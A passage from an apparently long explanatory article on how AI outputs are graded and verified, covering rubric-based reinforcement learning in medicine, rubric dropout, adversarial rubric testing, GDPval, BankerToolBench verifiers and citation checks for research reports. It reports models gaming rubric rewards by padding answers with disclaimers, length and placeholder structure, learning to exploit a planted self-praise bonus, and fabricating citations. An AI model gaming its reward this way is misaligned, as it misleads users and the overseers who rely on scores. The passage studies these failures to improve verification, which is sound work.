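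GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Since both verifiers make the same kinds of mistake, using one to check the other would probably miss some of them. Writing simpler criteria should help with partial credit. In Hisada and colleagues' project, the reviewing physicians often asked for criteria with several requirements to be split.

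### Better rubric scores, worse answers

To find out whether accurate grading would be enough, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 questions with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three reference judges compared each pair of answers twice. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

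Without the rubric, the judges also gave marks from 1 to 7 for particular qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics probably encouraged this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a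 model can add these to almost any answer.

Rubrics probably lean this way because a doctor can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead. Sadler tested a list of criteria by asking whether someone could produce a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. Here training moved the model towards such answers, although nobody asked it to produce them.

The 78.4% may exaggerate how much worse the answers became. Judges working without the rubric had instructions to mark a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one. On the scale for factual correctness, one or two errors also gave a 5 and five or more gave a 1. An answer almost three times as long will contain more errors even if the error rate stays the same, and that seems to be what happened. Answers that met more of the criteria for including things contained more false claims,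 but no larger a share of their claims was false. A patient might still prefer the shorter answer, since each false claim can do harm.

Better verification helped here too. In medicine, the overall mark fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, but by only 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The effect was milder on HealthBench, where the overall mark fell by 0.24. The doctors' rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on being correct or leaving things out. This fits the explanation, but the drop could also be smaller because the model hadn't trained on those rubrics. Scale AI sells training data, so it stands to gain if developers decide that cheap, automatically written rubrics aren't good enough. But it had also promoted rubric rewards, and this paper documents their faults.

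### Changing which criteria count

If a model exploits a criterion because meeting it always earns the same reward, one remedy is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also partly from Scale AI, leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The final tests use the full rubric.

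They were particularly concerned with generic criteria such as "well-organized". A model can meet this criterion on every question by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. With dropout, this trick is rewarded only some of the time. Late in their ordinary science run, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

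GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, judged the answers separately. The table shows Sonnet's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
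|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout raised scores late in training by 2 points on the medical test and 7 on ResearchQA. The largest medical gain, 3 points, came with a smaller model. Peak scores hardly differ with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. A developer who can regularly check answers with the expensive judge might do just as well by stopping a run without dropout at its peak. Dropout is still attractive because it adds almost no expense and doesn't require knowing when the score has peaked.

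Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than using all of them. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the 16 answers differ most also did slightly worse, scoring 27.0% late in the medical run, perhaps because those are the criteria the model is just learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when two criteria require the same thing, because one often remains when the other is dropped. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the results in both subjects and at every model size.

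Developers can also update the criteria. In one method, which Mahmoud and colleagues cite, a model compares pairs of answers during training and uses the differences to write new criteria. Developers have used rubrics that evolve in a similar way to train agents that write research reports. Updating the criteria ought to help with mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as the false claim about fever, because the new criteria can be based on the answers the model is giving. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend testing this approach on the problem they found but did not test it themselves.

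### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can look for loopholes before training starts. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a strong model can exploit rubrics that other models write, using questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question required a single figure for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no trials of whether it prevents infection. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence was missing scored 36.

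Across 150 such questions, the attacking model exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. Telling the rubric writers to guard against unsupported claims did not solve the problem. But when the rubric followed a prepared statement of what the evidence does and doesn't support, none of 45 attacks on especially hard questions succeeded. The rates depend heavily on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. Three set-ups for this check gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same 45 rubrics and attacks.

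*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to improve a rubric. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric adds a check on the location.

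In tests on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the revised rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Longer checklists don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out a full bad answer.

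Models trained with the revised rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or style. That suggests the models weren't just writing longer answers, but the researchers didn't measure reward hacking directly, and they worked with general chat requests. In medicine, the judge that confirms a defect would have to detect subtle clinical errors, and its mistakes could add bad criteria to the rubric.

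### Detecting reward hacking during training

The share of new credits that stronger judges reject is a direct measure of reward hacking, but it takes three expensive verdicts for every criterion at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge. At each check, they show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how likely the same model would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. The signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, is the average of

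log *p*(word | question) − log *p*(word | question and rubric)

over the words, or more exactly the word fragments, in these answers. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, the difference is log(0.25/0.50), or −0.69. A gap close to zero means that the model now writes much the same answers without the rubric as with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' score, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the gap peaked in the middle of training, which could serve as a signal to stop, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The practical gain was small in these runs. Stopping when the gap peaked left the reference score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training reward.

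When the original medical model could see the rubric, its answers scored 0.75 with the reference judges. Without the rubric, training with GPT-4o-mini never raised its score above 0.38. For repair loops, this suggests that a developer who already has a rubric for the task may gain more by showing it to the agent than by training the agent on thousands of other rubrics. However, an agent that sees the rubric can also exploit anything the rubric fails to check.

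A detector of reward hacking is hard to test because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by building a known flaw into the reward. They add a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and track the reward with and without the bonus. The score of a small model trained on HealthBench rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained without the bonus, but fell to 36.1 when it was trained with the bonus for self-praise.

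The model learned to exploit the planted flaw in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, because ordinary training reinforced the feature along with the good content. Wang and colleagues use these known starting points to test an AI agent that reads the training logs and tries to identify when the hacking began.

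## Office work: GDPval's comparisons and checklists for bankers' files

Much office work ends in a file, such as an Excel budget, a set of slides or a legal memo. Readers judge its figures, reasoning and layout together, so a verifier has to assess all three. Two large projects have evaluated this kind of work in opposite ways. OpenAI asked experts which of two deliverables was better, without giving them a list of criteria. Handshake AI, a company that recruits professionals for AI projects, had investment bankers write roughly 150 criteria for each task.

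### Which of two files is better

OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including film editors, social workers and real estate agents. OpenAI picked the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP, and within them the computer-based occupations whose workers earn the most in total. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the expert's deliverable. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

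One of the public tasks, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, requires a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan has to show where five musicians and their amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers go, number the speakers counterclockwise, and include matching lists of inputs and outputs. A criterion for the numbering would be easy to write, but it is harder to say in advance what lets a stage crew understand the drawing at a glance.

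Pairwise comparison avoids this problem. An expert in the occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. The comparisons aren't perfectly blind, because the experts may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's name occasionally appeared in its deliverables.

In the original study, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, whose files beat or tied with the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The top figure in later results, again counting ties, was about 74%. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins without ties.

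A win rate doesn't show how bad the losing files were. OpenAI had other experts review GPT-5 files that had lost. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real life. Most often they found the file usable but weaker than the human one. In 23% of the ratings, they thought the model's file was better.

It is also unclear which qualities decided the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of plain-text tasks, but 46% of tasks that called for a PDF and 48% of those that called for PowerPoint slides. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Good formatting may therefore have won Claude many comparisons, although the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

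### OpenAI's automated grader

OpenAI also trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. A judge's score for each comparison is 1 if the judge prefers the model's file, 0 if the judge prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement as the average of

1 − |*H* − *A*|,

where *H* is the expert's score and *A* the grader's. If both prefer the same file, this is 1. If they prefer opposite files, it is 0, and if only one of them calls a tie, it is 0.5. On this measure the grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

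The gap of about five points is larger than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above that and the grader 15.7, so the grader achieved about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. The experts' own agreement rate is also low, considering that they spent over an hour on each comparison.

The grader agreed with experts most often about the weakest models, whose files were easy to tell from a professional's. Such a grader is hard to rely on for long, because its verdicts become less dependable as models' work improves. The grader also agreed less often with experts about the more capable OpenAI models. It is itself an OpenAI model, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses.

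OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, so it can't grade a task that requires finding music online, and it can run only Python, which rules out some programming tasks. It also lacks some fonts, so a file may render differently than it would on the user's computer, and it handles sounds other than speech poorly.

For these reasons OpenAI still recommends human experts and offers the grader only as a cheaper stand-in. The study's own figures show why people want one. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, and its file beat the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and does the task herself whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

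4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If she keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is 113.5 / 0.39, or 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. An instant verifier that never made mistakes would cut this to 4.5 / 0.39, or less than 12 minutes. The calculation is too optimistic because it assumes that every task is equally difficult, but it does show that nearly all the time goes into reviewing. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, repeated attempts would take the expert more than twice as long as doing the work alone.

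An agent can do part of the review itself. Many of GPT-5's losses came from obvious formatting errors, so the researchers told it to convert each file into images and inspect them before submitting. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate against the experts rose by 5 percentage points. But the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%. Evidently the model often inspected a faulty slide and either failed to detect the error or couldn't fix it.

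### Models that rank other models

In late 2026, GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' widely reported version of GDPval, uses no human judges. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes comparing the models' files with one another instead of with an expert's. For each comparison, GDPval-AA draws one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Tasks with sound or video always go to Gemini. The judge receives the documents as both text and images. An earlier version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Using models from three companies should dilute any favouritism, but it won't correct for biases that all three share.

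Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)),

where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash serves as the fixed point, at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each of these ratings has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the three are effectively tied. Even if the ten-point gap between the first and the third is real, it gives Claude only a 51% chance of winning a comparison.

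The original GDPval compared every model with a professional, so an employer could use the win rate to judge how a model's work compared with a professional's. An Elo rating based on comparisons among models only shows how the models rank against each other.

Artificial Analysis leaves GDPval-AA out of its main index and uses its own test, AA-Briefcase, which combines the two methods. A model works through tasks from a weeks-long business project with thousands of source files. Judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, then compare pairs of submissions on depth of analysis and presentation. This division seems sensible, since it reserves comparisons for qualities that are hard to state as criteria. But the judges who mark the criteria see only the submitted files, not the sources those files cite. Their instructions are to check that a citation is specific and well formed,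 so an accurate-looking reference to the wrong document can pass.

The Remote Labor Index still relies on human judges, who decide whether an agent's work on a real paid freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025.

### Bankers write their standards down

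*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Handshake AI, covers a single occupation in much more detail. It contains 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do for their superiors. A typical task requires the agent to model a leveraged buyout (the purchase of a company mostly with borrowed money) and deliver a workbook that a client could use. Bankers took five hours per task on average, and 21 hours for the longest.

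Each criterion is pass or fail and has a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, depending on how much it matters. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the deliverable passes. One criterion requires first-year earnings per share after a merger to be within five cents of $2.70. Others cover the names of spreadsheet tabs, colour coding, legal disclaimers, and whether the numbers in the slides match those in the workbook.

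The rubrics became this long because shorter ones missed too much. At first, Handshake asked committees of bankers to grade one another's files and an AI agent's files however they liked. Different bankers pointed out "vastly different flaws in the same deliverables". They struggled to agree on criteria, and their rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly. Handshake then gave them draft criteria written by a model, target weights for six categories, and templates that only needed key figures filled in. At least four bankers worked on each task before it entered the benchmark.

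Adding up scores still has the problem Sadler saw, even with a long rubric. In this work, a file can score above 95 out of 100 and still be unfit to send to a client. GPT-5.4, the best of nine models tested in spring 2026, passed a little over half of the criteria by weight, but it passed every criterion marked critical on only 2% of tasks. Bankers who rated AI-made files without the rubric found none they could send as is. Lau and colleagues looked for the score cut-off that best matched the bankers' ratings of which files needed at most light edits. GPT-5.4 cleared it on 16% of tasks, and newer models probably do better.

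### Counting the faults a verifier finds

There are too many criteria for a human to mark every file, so Handshake built a verifier called Gandalf. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduced BankerVerifierBench to test Gandalf and competing verifiers. The researchers drew 24 of the 100 tasks at random and had an AI agent do each one. Two practising bankers then separately marked all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected mistakes.

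The two bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.82. The two physicians in the Japanese study had a kappa of only 0.51, and GDPval's experts agreed 70.8% of the time. One reason the bankers agreed more is that many of their criteria contain the answer, so anyone who can read a spreadsheet can check whether a figure is "within ±5% of $102.1bn". Templates and reviewers had already settled bankers' disagreements about what makes a good file while the rubrics were being written, so the high kappa doesn't show that bankers agree about that.

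The agents' files met 66.3% of the criteria, so a verifier that marked every criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. Dücker and colleagues therefore use F1, as in the medical studies, but only for the verdict "unmet". Marking every criterion as met then scores 0 and marking every criterion as unmet scores 0.504, so a useful verifier has to score well above 0.504.

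In an average run, Gandalf identified 716 of the 831 unmet criteria and missed the other 115. It also wrongly marked as unmet 111 criteria that the files had met. Its F1 score was therefore (2 × 716) / (2 × 716 + 111 + 115), or 0.864.

### A verifier that opens the files

A simpler verifier would convert each file to text and give the text to a language model, but the conversion loses information that bankers care about. For example, a workbook cell that shows 2.70 may contain a formula that divides net income by the number of shares, or somebody may have typed the number in. Both look the same as text, but only the formula's result updates when a banker changes an assumption about the merger. One BankerToolBench criterion requires a table of alternative scenarios to use Excel's own data-table function or an equivalent formula, which a verifier can check only in the original file.

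Gandalf is itself an agent. It works in a copy of the environment where the first agent did the task, with the same software and sources of market data. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and what code to run, and in what order, then gives a verdict with reasons and evidence. It can't change the original files it is grading.

Dücker and colleagues compared it with three other verifiers, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. The costs are for one pass over all 24 tasks.

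| Verifier | How it checks a criterion | Wrong verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens the files and chooses its own checks | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the files | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Reads a log of the agent's actions, but not the files | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Finds and reads files in planned steps | 18.5% | $53.25 |

Gandalf was slightly more accurate than Archipelago, with an F1 of 0.864 against 0.852, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Gandalf is clearly cheaper to run, because it opens a workbook once and checks about fifty criteria in the same session, whereas Archipelago and AutoRubric call the model separately for each criterion. With the larger model GPT-5.4, AutoRubric cost $189 on a single task, and the researchers stopped the test.

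The agents' own work on the 24 tasks had cost $14.36. Three of the four verifiers cost more than three times as much as that, and Gandalf cost about two thirds as much. Wei's observation that many tasks are easier to check than to do therefore didn't hold for those three, at least in money.

The choice of model mattered a lot for some verifiers. When both ran on GPT-5.4-Mini, Gandalf reached 0.883 for $14.00, while Archipelago fell to 0.742 and cost $20.78. The number of criteria per session made less difference to the score. Gandalf did best with 16 at a time, at 0.880, and with four it did slightly worse and cost almost three times as much.

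Handshake created both the benchmark and the winning verifier, Gandalf, but the results don't depend on anything unique to Gandalf. RewardKit, which another team developed around the same time, also has an agent examine the original files. Its F1 was within 0.012 of Gandalf's on all four models the researchers tried, and it cost 24% to 44% less.

The result was less one-sided in a test on 24 personal errands, such as arranging appointments and sending messages. Gandalf again had the highest F1 of the four, 0.955, but AutoRubric reached 0.934 for less than a fifth of the cost. Sending a message leaves a clear entry in the log of an agent's actions, so a verifier that reads only the log can do well. Archipelago, which nearly matched Gandalf on the bankers' files, scored only 0.842.

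### Where the mistakes are

Dücker and colleagues grouped the criteria by what a verifier has to do to check them. Gandalf's error rate was 4.8% for checking whether a figure matches its source, 4.9% for checking whether a required section or file is there, and 7.0% for recalculating a figure. Its error rates were highest for judging visual presentation, at 16.1%, and for tracing a value from one place to another, at 15.4%.

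All four verifiers had trouble with both. Their error rates on visual presentation ranged from 16.1% to 25.0%. OpenAI similarly found that GPT-5 still submitted badly formatted slides after viewing images of them.

Tracing values is hard for a different reason. Suppose a company's price is $2.4 billion on a slide, "about $2.5 billion" in a memo, and $2.44 billion as calculated in the workbook's valuation tab. The verifier has to find all three numbers, recognise that they refer to the same thing, and decide whether they differ because of rounding or because somebody forgot to update a file. Opening the files isn't enough to determine why the numbers differ. AutoRubric, which never opened them, had a slightly lower error rate here than Gandalf, 14.1%.

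Written advice about banking didn't help either. Gandalf normally receives a page of guidance on the profession's conventions, written once for all the tasks. In a separate test, F1 was 0.877 with the guidance and 0.881 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The guidance made Gandalf stricter, so it caught slightly more faults but raised slightly more false alarms. The most likely explanation is that the bankers had already put what they knew into the criteria. Guidance may still help with less detailed rubrics.

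Two verifiers with nearly the same F1 can make very different mistakes. The table compares Gandalf running on two models, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | F1 | Unmet criteria accepted | Met criteria rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 2.7% | 16.3% |

GPT-6.1-Sol looks like the better choice for deciding whether a file can go to a client, despite its lower F1, because it misses far fewer faults. The choice is less clear for a repair loop, because about a quarter of GPT-6.1-Sol's complaints would be wrong, compared with 13% of Gemini's, and an agent that acts on a wrong complaint may damage correct work.

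Nobody has yet shown that a more accurate verifier of this kind produces better agents. Lau and colleagues argue that Gandalf is good enough for training because it was 88.2% accurate in an earlier test, above a threshold of about 85% from other research. But Dücker and colleagues measured only agreement with bankers, and they say they did not test the effect on training. They also used only one set of files per task, from agents that had never trained against Gandalf. In the medical experiments, GPT-4o-mini's error rate before training poorly predicted how many false credits it gave later.

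### Faults in the rubric itself

Gandalf takes the rubric as given. If a criterion is bad, applying it accurately produces the wrong verdict more consistently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists faults that arise when a language model writes the criteria. The agents it studies do errands in a web browser, such as booking a table, but most of the faults could occur in any rubric.

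One fault is that a rubric can include requirements the user never set. A user asked an agent to find a live music event on the ticket site Eventbrite and then find songs by the artists on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and the addresses of the songs, so an agent that did only what the user asked would lose points on all three. Rosset and colleagues now instruct the model to include only what the task needs. The coding test that required a function called `get_annotation` had a similar fault, although a test at least reflects what one real programmer did.

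Another problem is counting one error twice. In one task, the agent had to list the members of the pop groups NSYNC and Backstreet Boys, find the one with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and reported his net worth. Suppose each of the three steps is worth two points. If the verifier accepts only Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent gets 2/6 because of one mistake. Rosset and colleagues judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, which gives it 4/6.

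The user still has the wrong man's net worth, so the verifier gives a second verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This verdict can also differ from the score for the steps when the agent does nothing wrong, for instance if a shop's website demands a login that the user never supplied. The step score is useful for training because it shows which part to fix, but a user mostly cares about the second verdict.

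Double counting is probably common in financial work, because each number in a model feeds into the next. If an agent starts with the wrong figure for a company's earnings, the valuation, debt ratios and returns will all miss their expected values, and a rubric like the bankers' may penalise each one. Those penalties could be appropriate for a file meant for a client, but they are less useful as feedback, because the agent sees a dozen errors listed when only one cell needs correcting.

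The third fault is writing the rubric after seeing the answer. In an early version of the system, a model wrote the criteria and scored the agent's work in one step. The criteria tended to be lenient ones that the agent could meet. Rosset and colleagues separated the steps, so the model now writes the rubric from the task alone.

Handshake's bankers, by contrast, studied an AI agent's file before they finished each rubric. They were looking for ways such files go wrong, which are hard to identify from the task alone, and they didn't have to justify a score they had already given. A rubric written this way can fit one agent's mistakes too closely and miss another's. Their reviewers had instructions to reject criteria that were too specific to a single output.

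Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, a rubric that requires both will fail every purchase. The fix is to mark such criteria as conditional and leave out the ones that don't apply.

Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of their verifier's improvement in agreement with humans. On two sets of browser tasks, the finished verifier accepted 1% and 8% of failed runs, but rejected almost a third of the successful ones. In the set where two people had labelled every run, the verifier's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.58, about the same as the two people's kappa with each other.

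The same experiment raises a doubt about using human agreement as the yardstick, since overlooking the same fault can lead two people to agree. After people had judged whether the task was done, the researchers showed them the verifier's reasons. The people then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, 31 times out of 34 from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation. But one annotator described filling gaps in the evidence with background knowledge that was "likely true". Mahmoud and colleagues found that this was also one of three common errors in model verifiers.

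### Faults that no criterion mentions

Even a careful rubric can't anticipate everything an agent might do. A user asked one of the browser agents to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. Rosset and colleagues' verifier makes a separate pass over each run to look for such side effects and adds a penalty if it finds one.

In documents, the equivalent is a false statement that no criterion covers. The legal AI company Harvey ran studies in which lawyers compared pairs of thorough responses, and fabricated content was one of the main reasons for preferring the other response. Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey on a test in which agents write memos, disclosure schedules and other legal documents from a set of case files. Three model judges mark each document against a rubric (the median rubric has 55 criteria), but a document with one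 serious fabrication scores zero.

To find fabrications, one judge lists every statement that seems to contradict the case files or to have no basis in them. A second judge then tries to dismiss each item by checking it against the files, much as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does with reported gaps in a proof. The check covers only claims about the case itself, so a memo that misstates the law or cites a judgment that doesn't exist can still pass.

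## Research reports: checking facts, sources and analysis

A verifier can check a legal memo against the case files it was based on, but a research report draws on the open web, so the verifier has to find and read the sources too. AI companies now sell "deep research" agents, which run dozens of searches and turn the results into a long report with citations.

### Five questions about one paragraph

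Suppose an agent writes this invented paragraph for a city council:

> Passengers made 50,000 trips on the city's night buses in 2025, up 20% from 40,000 in 2024 (transport authority, annual report). The city extended the service to 3 a.m. in January 2025 (council minutes). The longer hours therefore attracted the new passengers, and the city should extend the hours on its other routes.

It has at least five faults, and they need different kinds of checks.

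| Question | Fault | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link to the council minutes is dead | A program |
| Does it support the claim? | The figures in the annual report include night trams | A model that opens the report |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Going from 40,000 to 50,000 is a rise of 25% | A program, once a model has picked out the numbers |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Trips may have risen for another reason | A model can raise the doubt, but resolving it takes more data |
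| Is the important evidence there? | The city halved night fares in the same month | A model with search if it thinks to look, or an expert |

The missing fare cut is the hardest to find because nothing in the text points to it. A transport planner would know from experience to check fares. A model might check them too, but no search can prove that nothing else is missing. The city also needs an expert to decide how strong the evidence should be before it spends money on more buses.

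### Working links and unsupported claims

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses that ten models and agents had cited. Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% didn't open. The researchers counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the cited addresses were invented, though the archive is incomplete, so some of those pages may once have existed.

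Letting a model test its links and replace the dead ones fixes most of them. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program that tests links, and let three models use it while they answered 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did much worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors.

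A working link can still lead to an irrelevant page. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 had cited a Chinese data sheet for an electronic component and two Stack Overflow programming questions to support an analysis of delivery riders in India. All three pages exist, so a link checker would pass them.

More often the cited page is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, fetched each cited page, and used a model to compare it with the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, it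 fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Many of the unsupported claims may be true. A claim counted as unsupported if the page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it, or the model's check was inconclusive. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have checked some claims against pages that the writer never meant as sources for them.

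In a repair loop, the agent has to know why a citation failed, because it should delete an invented claim but only needs to add a source to a true one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases in systems where several agents pass notes to one another. For each sentence, a model looks for supporting passages in what the agent received. If it finds none, the agent made the claim up. Otherwise the model checks whether those passages had citations, and whether the agent copied all the citations it needed.

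This procedure matched the final human label on 76% of 50 sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two people. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, it traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were fabrications, and the rest were citation mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then told the agent not to use uncited information and gave it the original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised the share of properly supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

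### When the reference answer may be wrong

Checking a data analysis is harder than checking a percentage because two competent analysts can get different answers from the same file. *DataPraxis* (Jia, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that creates training tasks for data analysts. One model writes criteria using earlier findings about the data and two other models' solutions. It is told that the reference conclusions may be wrong. Another model tests each criterion by recalculating the result from the data, and it must not treat agreement between the solutions as proof.

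One task used 149,116 rows of sales from three coffee shops and required a report on which products to sell together. A common measure for this is lift,

lift = *n*AB × *N* / (*n*A × *n*B),

where *N* is the number of baskets, *n*A and *n*B are the numbers containing each product, and *n*AB is the number containing both. A lift above 1 means that customers buy the two together more often than chance would predict.

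A draft criterion required the report to find a lift above 1 for bakery items and tea. The two appear together in 7,983 baskets. Across all 116,790 baskets, chance would produce about 8,700 such baskets, so the lift is 0.92. But if the analyst counts only the 28,904 baskets with more than one category of product, chance would produce about 6,700, and the lift is 1.20. The two reference solutions used different sets of baskets, and the draft criterion would have failed a correct report that used all 116,790.

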